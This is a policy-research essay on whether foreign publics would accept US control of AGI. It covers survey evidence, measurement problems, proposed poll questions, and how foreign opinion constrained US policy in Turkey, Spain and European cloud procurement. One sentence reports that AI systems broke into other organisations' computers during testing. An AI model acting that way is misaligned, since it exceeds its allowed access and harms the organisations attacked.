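In the median foreign country in Pew's 2025 survey, 36% of people trusted the United States. If half of them and 10% of the others would accept American control, total acceptance would be about 24%. If the shares were 80% and 40%, it would be about 54%. The same level of trust is therefore compatible with either a clear minority or a majority accepting American control. No survey has measured how many people in either group would accept it.

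### Can people answer questions about AGI?

People often answer survey questions they have never thought about. The political scientist Philip Converse made the classic case for this in 1964, using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, so many people changed their answers, and with so little pattern, that most seemed to be guessing. Only a small group held a firm opinion.

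Respondents are likely to make such guesses about AGI. Poushter and colleagues found that about half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard a lot about AI in 2025, but only 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Even fewer can have thought about who should control AGI, which people may never have heard of. India matters most here because, across the foreign countries Pew surveyed, more than half of the people who trusted the United States on AI lived in India.

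Even people who know the term "AGI" may disagree about its meaning. In the 2024 British poll, 20% thought human-level AI already existed, and half thought an AI would need to feel emotions to be as smart as a human. If asked about American control of AGI, some of these people would think of ChatGPT and others of a conscious machine.

Wording also has a large effect. In one YouGov poll, 75% of Britons said they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. But when YouGov asked people in nine countries to choose up to three items from a list of possible causes of human extinction, an average of only 13% chose robots or AI, one point fewer than chose the bees dying out. Both results can be true, since people can be concerned about AI and still consider nuclear war more likely. A government that saw only one of them would misjudge public opinion. GovAI's *What does the public think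 about AI*, a review of the research, advises particular caution in using such findings to make decisions.

Another weakness of questions about the future is that respondents risk nothing by answering. A German who rejects American AGI in a survey doesn't have to give up a cancer treatment that it discovered, and a Filipino can accept it without knowing whether the Philippines would get access. Their answers could change a lot once they had something to lose.

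### Comparing countries, and countries without polls

The same answer can mean different things in different countries. Gary King and colleagues showed this in 2004 when they asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in what their governments did. Chinese respondents rated their own say higher, although Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party. The researchers also asked everyone to rate the political influence of the same imaginary people, described in short stories. When they used these ratings to correct for differences in how people used the scale, Mexican respondents ranked higher.

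Nobody appears to have used this method to measure trust on AI. Nigerians gave high ratings to the United States, China and the EU alike, which could reflect real trust or a habit of answering generously. A pollster could find out which by asking Nigerians and Germans to rate the same imaginary country, such as one that built a powerful AI, consulted its neighbours and then ignored half of their requests.

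The 36 foreign publics Pew surveyed in 2026 didn't include China, Russia, Iran, Egypt or Ethiopia. Where researchers can run surveys under authoritarian governments, people may hide what they think. Researchers can get around this with a list experiment. Half of the respondents see a few harmless statements, and the other half see the same statements plus a sensitive one. Everyone says only how many they agree with. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60% must agree with the sensitive one, though nobody has revealed their own answer.

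In 2019, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg published four such experiments from China. Support for the government was about 25 points higher when they asked people directly. Chinese respondents might similarly exaggerate their hostility to American AI if they think that is the safe answer. This could also partly explain Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that Chinese people prefer national rules for AI, although respondents have less reason to worry about what an answer reveals when they are choosing between two complicated proposals.

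### Would the results be different now?

Nearly all the cross-national evidence predates September 2026, when public attention to AI risks rose sharply. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, write that human loss of control over AI has become a more pressing concern and that even the leaders of AI companies are calling for a slowdown. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of such warnings.

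The surge may have done more to make existing worries important to people than to create new ones. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival, close to the British figure of 75% from before the surge. GZERO Media reports that in June many respondents in the 15-country Public First poll already described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

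It is unclear whether more attention would help or hurt American claims to control AGI. Lundgren and Tallberg expect public opinion to respond to events, as it did for nuclear power, and found that people who see AI as risky want safety more strongly. A frightened public might want the most capable country to take charge, or might refuse to let any single country have such a dangerous technology. Surveys from before September can't settle this, and a new survey would need to repeat some of their questions to show what has changed.

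### Legitimacy withheld

The evidence can support at least three conclusions about how foreign publics would see American control of AGI. The most pessimistic for the United States is that they would deny it has any right to decide how AGI is used. People usually expect some say in decisions that affect them, and foreigners have none in the US government. Across the countries Pew surveyed in 2026, a median of only 32% thought the United States took the interests of countries like theirs into account. AGI would greatly increase the power of a government that most of them already consider selfish, and by the time they found out how it used that power, they might be unable to resist.

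This is also why a friendlier president might not be enough. Even when opinion of the United States was at its highest under Biden, most Canadians and French people thought the country didn't consider their interests. And if people object to having no say, they would still object under a well-meaning US government.

But having no say doesn't always prevent trust. In Pew's 2025 survey, a median of 48% across the non-EU countries, including the United States, trusted the EU to regulate AI, although their governments have no vote in it. Similarly, 64% of Indians and 79% of Nigerians trusted the United States to regulate AI, despite having no vote there. On average, Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents rated even the less popular kinds of AI rules above the midpoint of the scale. They don't seem to reject every arrangement that falls short of what they want, although they weren't rating American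 control.

Foreign publics therefore seem least likely to see a US-controlled AGI as legitimate where they distrust the United States and have a realistic alternative. The publics of France, Canada and Australia do distrust the United States, but they have a realistic alternative only if the EU or a group of middle powers could build its own AGI, or at least bargain for a share in an American one.

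### Legitimacy on conditions, or as the lesser evil

People may instead be willing to accept American control if it comes with safeguards. Conditions greatly affect how they judge AI for other purposes. In the 2024 British poll, 38% supported using AI to diagnose patients and 35% opposed it. Support rose to 73% if a human doctor double-checked the diagnosis, and to 65% if patients could choose whether to use the system. When patients would have no choice, over two-thirds were opposed.

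For AGI, outside inspectors might correspond to the second doctor, and a right to opt out to the patient's choice. Jungherr and colleagues call public opinion on military AI "conditionally permissive", so conditions may matter even for weapons. After reports that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during testing, YouGov found that 64% of Britons supported making companies legally liable for damage by AI and 61% supported stricter government rules on testing, while 24% favoured self-regulation.

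Some of these conditions would be popular in the United States too. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten Americans think it is extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half say the same about competing with China. American voters would support a government that put safety first, but it would be harder to persuade them to give other countries a veto.

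Fear of China could also lead foreign publics to accept a US-controlled AGI. In Public First's 2026 poll, people trusted American models more than Chinese ones on balance, and the public in Japan, India and the Philippines clearly prefers the United States to China. If one of the two had to control AGI, most people in those three countries would presumably choose the United States.

This argument is weaker elsewhere. By 2026, people in most of Pew's countries had a better opinion of China than of the United States. Even in Britain in 2024, slightly more people said they would rather develop AI responsibly and let countries like China lead than race for the frontier. One 76-year-old woman who disagreed told Public First that "China is far too powerful as it is!"

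People can also prefer a US-controlled AGI as the lesser evil without accepting US authority. A Japanese person who prefers American to Chinese AGI might still think that neither country has the right to decide for Japan, and might see no reason to comply once Japan had an alternative.

### No settled view

Many people abroad may not yet have a view on whether a US-controlled AGI would be legitimate, since many are undecided even about AI in general. *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey in which 2,000 people in the UK responded to six general statements, such as "AI is positive for humanity". For each statement, between 26% and 34% neither agreed nor disagreed. If that many people in a country with heavy news coverage of AI have no clear view on such general questions, far more probably have none on which government should control AGI.

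Stable poll results don't necessarily mean that people have settled opinions. The share of Britons who expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s was 49% in 2023 and 47% in 2024, but it could have stayed this steady even if many people were guessing, as long as about equal numbers changed their minds in each direction.

Still, people's answers aren't entirely random. Lundgren and Tallberg included an attention check that told people to ignore a question about their news sources and tick "Radio" and "TikTok", and the main results were similar among those who passed. Across Pew's countries, trust in the United States on AI closely tracked opinion of the United States. People seem to work out an answer from things they do have opinions about, such as America, AI, their own government and safety.

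This third conclusion best describes the present, but the others could still prove right as predictions. When AGI becomes a concrete political issue, people who have no view now will form one, probably based on their opinion of the United States and the terms on offer. Most Filipinos might then consider a US-controlled AGI legitimate while most French people did not. Opinion in any country could also depend heavily on the event that first brings the issue to public attention, such as a cure for a common disease or a cyberattack.

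### Fair procedure or good results?

Experiments on international organisations give some idea of which terms would matter. In 2019, Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg published a survey experiment in four countries in different parts of the world. They described organisations that worked on the economy, climate or security, and randomly varied what they said about each organisation's procedures, such as whether decision-making was fair or democratic, and its performance, such as whether it solved problems effectively.

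Both procedure and performance affected how legitimate people considered an organisation to be. Fairness, expertise and democratic qualities all had some influence, and more of these qualities mattered for economic organisations than for security or climate organisations. An American AGI project would affect both the economy and security, so it isn't clear which result applies.

If the finding applies to AI, the United States could gain legitimacy abroad either by sharing decisions or by delivering benefits. Kenyans might value low-cost access to an AI doctor as much as a seat on a committee. Substance also mattered more in Lundgren and Tallberg's results for AI, where a focus on safety influenced people about four times as much as making the rules international.

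Good results can justify only so much, though. In Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, which covers dialogues in more than 70 countries, 28% of participants thought an AI should overrule existing rules or authorities when its calculations pointed to a better result. The other 72% didn't agree, even with the prospect of a better result. They were judging a machine, but many might feel the same about a foreign government that overrode their own because its AI had found a better policy.

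Procedure has a practical advantage over results as a source of legitimacy. The United States could offer allies a vote before AGI exists, but people can judge results only afterwards, when it may be too late to build legitimacy for the most important decisions, such as who gets access first.

These experiments also favour the organisation more than real life would. Respondents have no particular reason to doubt that an imaginary body is fair when they are told it is, but many would doubt the US government if it described its own project that way. In later experiments in Germany, the UK and the United States, Dellmuth and Tallberg found that statements by national governments and civil society groups changed perceived legitimacy more than statements by international organisations about themselves, and that criticism had more effect than praise. Germans would therefore probably pay more attention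 to their own government's view of an American AGI project than to US assurances, especially if that view was negative.

### Questions that would measure it

A survey could ask about legitimacy directly, but it would first have to describe AGI, since the term means little to most people. Interviewers could say, "Some companies are trying to build AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. It could do scientific research, run businesses and plan military operations." They could then ask five questions, filling in the name of the respondent's country.

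1. "How much have you thought about who should control AI like this?" The options would be a lot, a little and not at all. This would help separate existing opinions from those that people form during the interview.

2. "Suppose an American company builds this AI, and the US government decides who may use it and for what. Does the United States have the right to make these decisions for [country]?" People could answer yes, only if [country] agrees first, no, or don't know. Other randomly chosen groups would get the same question about China or about a group of many countries, to show whether people object to the United States or to any outside control.

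3. "Suppose the United States bans one use of this AI everywhere, and [country]'s government thinks the ban is a mistake. Should [country] follow it?" Half of the respondents would hear that the United States wouldn't punish a refusal, and half that it would cut off access. Those in the first half who say yes would be the best evidence of perceived legitimacy, because they would be complying despite disagreement and without a threat. The difference between the halves would show how much compliance comes from fear.

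4. "Would you accept American control of this AI if [country] had a vote on major decisions and its people got the same access as Americans?" There would be four versions, with both features, only the vote, only the access, or neither. This would measure whether procedure or results matter more. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the effect of each feature would be about 6 points, so a country would need around 4,000 to detect effects of 3 or 4 points.

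5. "If either the United States or China had to control this AI, which would you prefer?" A follow-up would ask whether people would regard that country's control as rightful, put up with it, or want [country] to resist it. Someone who chose the United States and would merely put up with it sees it as the lesser evil.

Pollsters could also borrow two methods from AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of American voters. It paired each policy option with the strongest objection to it, and asked several questions in more than one wording. One objection to American control of AGI might be that other countries would have no say, and an objection to shared control might be that slow decisions would let China get ahead. A collapse in support after people heard the objection would show that the support had not been firm.

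Finally, the pollster should ask the same people again about a month later. Suppose some respondents have a fixed view on a yes-or-no question and the rest answer as if tossing a coin. Half of the coin-tossers will change their answer the second time, so if 30% of all respondents change, about 60% were guessing. Some people may have changed their minds for good reasons, which would make 60% an overestimate. If only 5% changed, the pollster could be fairly confident that most people had a real opinion about American control of AGI.

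## Does foreign public opinion limit what the United States can do?

Public opinion abroad can limit what the United States does, but only if other governments have something Washington needs and are willing to withhold it. In 2003, some governments refused to help with the Iraq war when their publics opposed it, while others helped anyway. Some European governments have recently chosen local cloud companies over American ones, though this seems to have more to do with officials' own worries than with public pressure. The United States still needs other countries' help to build AGI, although a decisive lead in AI could eventually make it less dependent on them.

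### From foreign voters to Washington

Foreigners can't vote American politicians out of office, so they have to influence the United States through their own governments. That takes several steps, and opposition could fail at any of them. Suppose most Dutch people opposed a US-controlled AGI. They would have to care enough to base their votes on it, and Dutch politicians would have to fear losing their seats over it. The Dutch government would then have to refuse something, such as a licence to export chip-making machines, and the United States would have to want those machines enough to change its plans.

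Governments can also refuse military bases, votes at the United Nations, public contracts, access to their citizens' data or sites for data centres. But they can lose jobs, aid or American protection by refusing, so leaders may choose to annoy their voters instead.

Public opinion may also matter when no country refuses a US request. Keohane and Katzenstein (2005), in *The Political Consequences of Anti-Americanism*, point out that American officials who expect a refusal may never make the request. Some observers thought officials had been holding back in this way since the 1990s, when most US allies ignored American pleas not to conclude a treaty banning landmines. Researchers who count only refusals would miss this effect.

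### A test in 58 countries

*In Search of Soft Power*, by the political scientists Goldsmith and Horiuchi (2012), tested whether public opinion of American foreign policy affected how 58 governments treated the United States in 2003. It used surveys from June 2002 to May 2003 that asked people whether American foreign policy had a positive, negative or no effect on their country. Each country's score was the positive share minus the negative share, and scores ranged from −56 in France and Vietnam to +79 in Albania.

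They then looked at three decisions by each government:

- whether it sent troops to Iraq by the end of 2003
- whether it brought into force an agreement not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court
- how often it voted with the United States on 14 UN resolutions that the State Department considered important.

Goldsmith and Horiuchi expected opinion to matter most for the first decision because the public cared about it most. Newspapers outside the United States published about ten times as many articles a month on the Iraq war as on the court, and usually more than twenty times as many as on the UN votes.

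The first two columns of results compare the 29 countries with the worst opinion of American policy to the other 29. The last two are estimates for an otherwise average country with a score of −41 or +12, after accounting for alliances, aid, trade, wealth and other differences.

| Decision | Worse opinion | Better opinion | Estimate at −41 | Estimate at +12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent troops to Iraq | 21% | 55% | 0.2% | 64.1% |
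| Brought a court agreement into force | 10% | 31% | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Share of UN votes with the US | 52% | 51% | 47.5% | 55.8% |

Public opinion had a large effect on the decision to send troops but little effect on the other two decisions. The eight-point gap in UN voting amounts to about one of the 14 votes.

The estimate for troops is less certain than it looks, because the model uses 12 variables to explain the decisions of 58 countries, only 22 of which sent troops. The Netherlands and Croatia had almost exactly the two scores in the table, yet the Dutch sent troops and the Croatians didn't. Other differences between countries mattered too.

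Policy could also have shaped opinion, if leaders who planned to send troops persuaded their voters first. To check this, Goldsmith and Horiuchi repeated the analysis with only the surveys that ended by January 2003, before the invasion. The effect of opinion on sending troops was smaller but still statistically significant. They also looked for a stronger effect in democracies and found none, though they had too few countries to be confident.

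### Does other research agree?

Keohane and Katzenstein had come to nearly the opposite conclusion, finding little evidence that anti-American opinion had hindered American diplomacy on trade, development or terrorism. NATO planned its deployment to Afghanistan while huge crowds protested against the coming war in Iraq, and Germany, which fiercely opposed that war, had 2,300 soldiers in Afghanistan by June 2004.

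The two studies mostly disagree about Iraq. Keohane and Katzenstein used a US Senate list of 49 countries in the "Coalition of the Willing". Among democracies, the median share of people with a favourable view of the United States was 72% in countries on the list and 63% in the rest, which they considered a slight difference at most. Goldsmith and Horiuchi object that a country could be on such a list without sending any troops. The official list included Turkey, which had refused to let American troops attack from its territory. Sending troops is a better test of whether opinion matters, because it is costly and voters notice it.

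More recent research suggests that public opinion may also affect decisions that few voters notice. Plouffe (2025), in *The public and the assembly*, found that governments vote more like a foreign country at the UN when their publics view that country more favorably. Plouffe argues that public attitudes may shape even obscure decisions because governments want a coherent foreign policy and officials have careers to protect. This is a correlation, and it might arise partly because hostile governments turn their publics against a country. Datta, in *Anti-Americanism and the Rise of World Opinion*, notes that systematic studies of the consequences of anti-Americanism are rare.

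None of this research is about AI. If salience works the same way for AI, voters would have more influence over a huge data centre near their town than over an export licence for chip-making machines. That would weaken the effect of public opinion on AGI, because the United States can find another data centre site much more easily than another source of those machines.

### Turkey refuses

In early 2003, the United States wanted to send 62,000 troops to Turkey to open a northern front against Iraq. It offered $6 billion in aid, part of which could support up to $24 billion in loan guarantees. Turkey's constitution required parliament to approve the deployment, and about 95% of Turks opposed the war, according to the Turkish ambassador to Washington. On 1 March, the motion got 264 votes, three short of the 267 it needed. More than 50,000 people protested outside parliament that day, according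 to *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress (Migdalovitz, 2003).

The ruling Justice and Development Party held 363 of the 550 seats, so it could have passed the motion easily. But its leaders allowed a free vote and made little effort to persuade their own members, 99 of whom voted against it. The powerful Turkish military didn't publicly back the motion beforehand, and the president suggested it was unconstitutional. The motion fell only three votes short, so any of these factors could have decided the result.

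Other researchers also attribute much of the Turkish vote to politicians. Taydaş and Özdamar (2013) emphasise the three problems named in their title, *A divided government, an ideological parliament, and an insecure leader*. Kesgin and Kaarbo (2010), in *When and how parliaments influence foreign policy*, point out that parliaments usually support a cabinet with a majority, which makes the Turkish vote unusual.

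Less than a month earlier, on 6 February, the same parliament had voted 308–193 to let American engineers prepare Turkish ports and airbases. MERIP's *Turkey's Dangerous Game* (2003) reports that the government held that vote in closed session to hide who had supported it. Politicians evidently feared their voters, but secrecy gave them some protection.

Goldsmith and Horiuchi note that Bulgaria's leaders also had strong reasons to support the United States, since they hoped for American help in joining NATO. Similar shares of Bulgarians (15%) and Turks (14%) thought American foreign policy was good for them, but only 28% of Bulgarians thought it was bad, compared with 66% of Turks. Bulgaria's parliament approved participation by 165 votes to none, with 48 abstentions. This suggests that a large indifferent group gives a government much more freedom than a large hostile one.

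The Turkish refusal deprived the United States of a northern front but didn't prevent the war. Turkey opened its airspace to American forces on 21 March, and the US Congress approved $1 billion in aid for Turkey, much less than the original offer. In October, the Turkish parliament voted to offer troops for Iraq, although most Turks still opposed involvement. Turkey never sent them because Iraq turned them down.

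### Spain joins, then leaves

Public opposition was almost as strong in Spain. DW's *Spain To Withdraw Troops From Iraq* (2004) cites polls in which 90% of people opposed Prime Minister José María Aznar's support for American foreign policy. Aznar's party, like Turkey's ruling party, had an absolute majority in parliament, but he stuck to his policy and sent about 1,300 soldiers.

Spain's opposition leader, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, promised in March 2003 to bring Spanish troops home from Iraq. Spaniards voted on 14 March 2004, three days after bombings in Madrid killed about 200 people. Zapatero's Socialists won 42.6% of the vote to the governing party's 37.6%. Statewatch's *Zapatero orders the return of Spanish troops from Iraq* (2004) reports that he ordered the withdrawal on 18 April, as his first announcement in office. Honduras and the Dominican Republic then said they would withdraw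 too.

It is unclear how much the war decided the election. Zapatero said near-total opposition to the war was a key reason for his victory, according to Dawn's *Spanish PM-elect blasts Bush, Blair*. DW instead emphasises anger at the government for withholding information about the bombings. Without the attacks, Aznar's party might have won, and the troops might have stayed. The withdrawal itself had 67% support in a poll reported by Expatica's *Two thirds of Spaniards back Zapatero over Iraq* (2004).

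In Turkey, public opinion could have an effect within weeks because parliament had to vote before troops arrived. In Spain, it had an effect only after more than a year and a change of government. Almost equally strong opposition led to opposite decisions in 2003, largely because Aznar was willing to defy it and the Turkish leaders were not willing to force their party to do the same.

Elections don't always change policy, either. In *Spanish Victor Says Iraq War Based on 'Lies'* (Los Angeles Times, 2004), the foreign policy analyst Ivo Daalder said that opponents of President Bush's foreign policy had won elections in Germany, South Korea and Spain, all big allied countries. Germany stayed out of Iraq and Spain withdrew its troops, but South Korea had troops there by the end of 2003.

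### Cloud contracts and AI since 2025

European governments now treat independence from foreign suppliers as a criterion when they buy cloud services. IT Home's *欧洲加速摆脱美国云服务依赖* (2026) ("Europe speeds up its move away from dependence on US cloud services"), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, reports that in April 2026 the European Commission awarded contracts worth up to €180 million over six years to four groups led by European companies. It also reports that the Dutch government signed an agreement that month with one of those companies, Germany's StackIT, and said this would reduce its reliance on suppliers outside Europe.

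France's intelligence service made a similar decision about AI when it dropped the American company Palantir over fears of relying too much on the United States, according to AFP's *French spies drop AI giant Palantir over US overreliance fears* (2026).

These decisions are consistent with the fall in European opinion of the United States, but there is little evidence that public opinion caused them. IT Home attributes the change in cloud purchasing to President Trump's return, American restrictions on technology and recent cloud outages, all of which can worry officials whatever their voters think. Spy agencies also face less public pressure than most buyers, so the Palantir decision more likely reflects distrust within the French government than public opinion. Two of the executives IT Home quotes work for German cloud providers, which gain business when governments avoid American suppliers.

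In June 2026, the United States ordered the suspension of access to two of Anthropic's AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, giving its allies a new reason to worry. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026) describes the resulting concern about British reliance on American technology. Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres*, considers the American "off switch" an investment risk for Canadian provinces that are betting on data centres. Adshead (2026), in *Data dive*, reports that by early July the EU and the UK had announced many measures to support their own technology.

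Governments have also kept working with American companies. One group that won the Commission's cloud contracts includes S3NS, a joint venture between Google Cloud and the French company Thales. S3NS has French security certification for handling sensitive data. *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* (Stan, 2026) reports that nearly every British public body still depends on large American cloud providers, although polls show that many Britons want to rely on them less. The Commission's contracts are also small. They average at most about €30 million a year, compared with the $2 trillion revenue gap that Adshead says Europe faces.

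Researchers could test whether public opinion influences these decisions by checking if governments moved away from American suppliers most where opinion of the United States fell most. They would also need to account for how many local alternatives each country has, since a government can't easily switch if nobody nearby sells what it needs.

### Would a decisive lead make allies unnecessary?

All this evidence comes from situations in which the United States wanted help from other countries. If it had a decisive lead in AI, it might use AGI to design its own chip-making machines, replace foreign researchers and build weapons that needed no foreign bases. Other governments could still refuse to cooperate, but their refusal would matter much less.

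The United States has sometimes sought allies even when it was powerful enough to act alone. *Power, Arms, and Allies* (Kreps 2007) found that structural factors explained its choices in military interventions after the Cold War better than domestic politics or international norms did. In Afghanistan, it fought largely alone but worked closely with allies after the main combat. *When Does the Mission Determine the Coalition*, also by Kreps, attributes this to how far ahead a state is looking and how much allies would help with the operation. By analogy, the United States might use AGI alone in an emergency but want partners to help govern it over decades. An AGI that could do most of the allies' work would weaken even that reason for cooperation.

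The main reply is that the United States has to build AGI first, and it can't easily do so alone. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. American AI companies also employ many researchers from abroad and sell to customers around the world. A few governments could therefore slow an American project considerably if they jointly refused to cooperate.

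Some of this dependence would last longer than the rest. AGI could do the work of foreign researchers almost immediately, and the US government could replace lost foreign revenue if it considered the project important enough. Chip factories would probably take years to build even with excellent designs. The Netherlands and Taiwan might therefore keep some influence after AGI arrived, while a country that only provided customers could lose its influence quickly.

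But the countries with the most influence also have a lot to lose by refusing. Taiwan relies on American support against China, and the United States could respond to a Dutch refusal by cutting off the country's access to AI. Their governments might cooperate even if most voters objected, as Aznar's government did in Spain. Spanish voters could reverse his decision a year later by electing a government that brought the soldiers home. If the chips had already been used to build AGI, a new government could undo much less.
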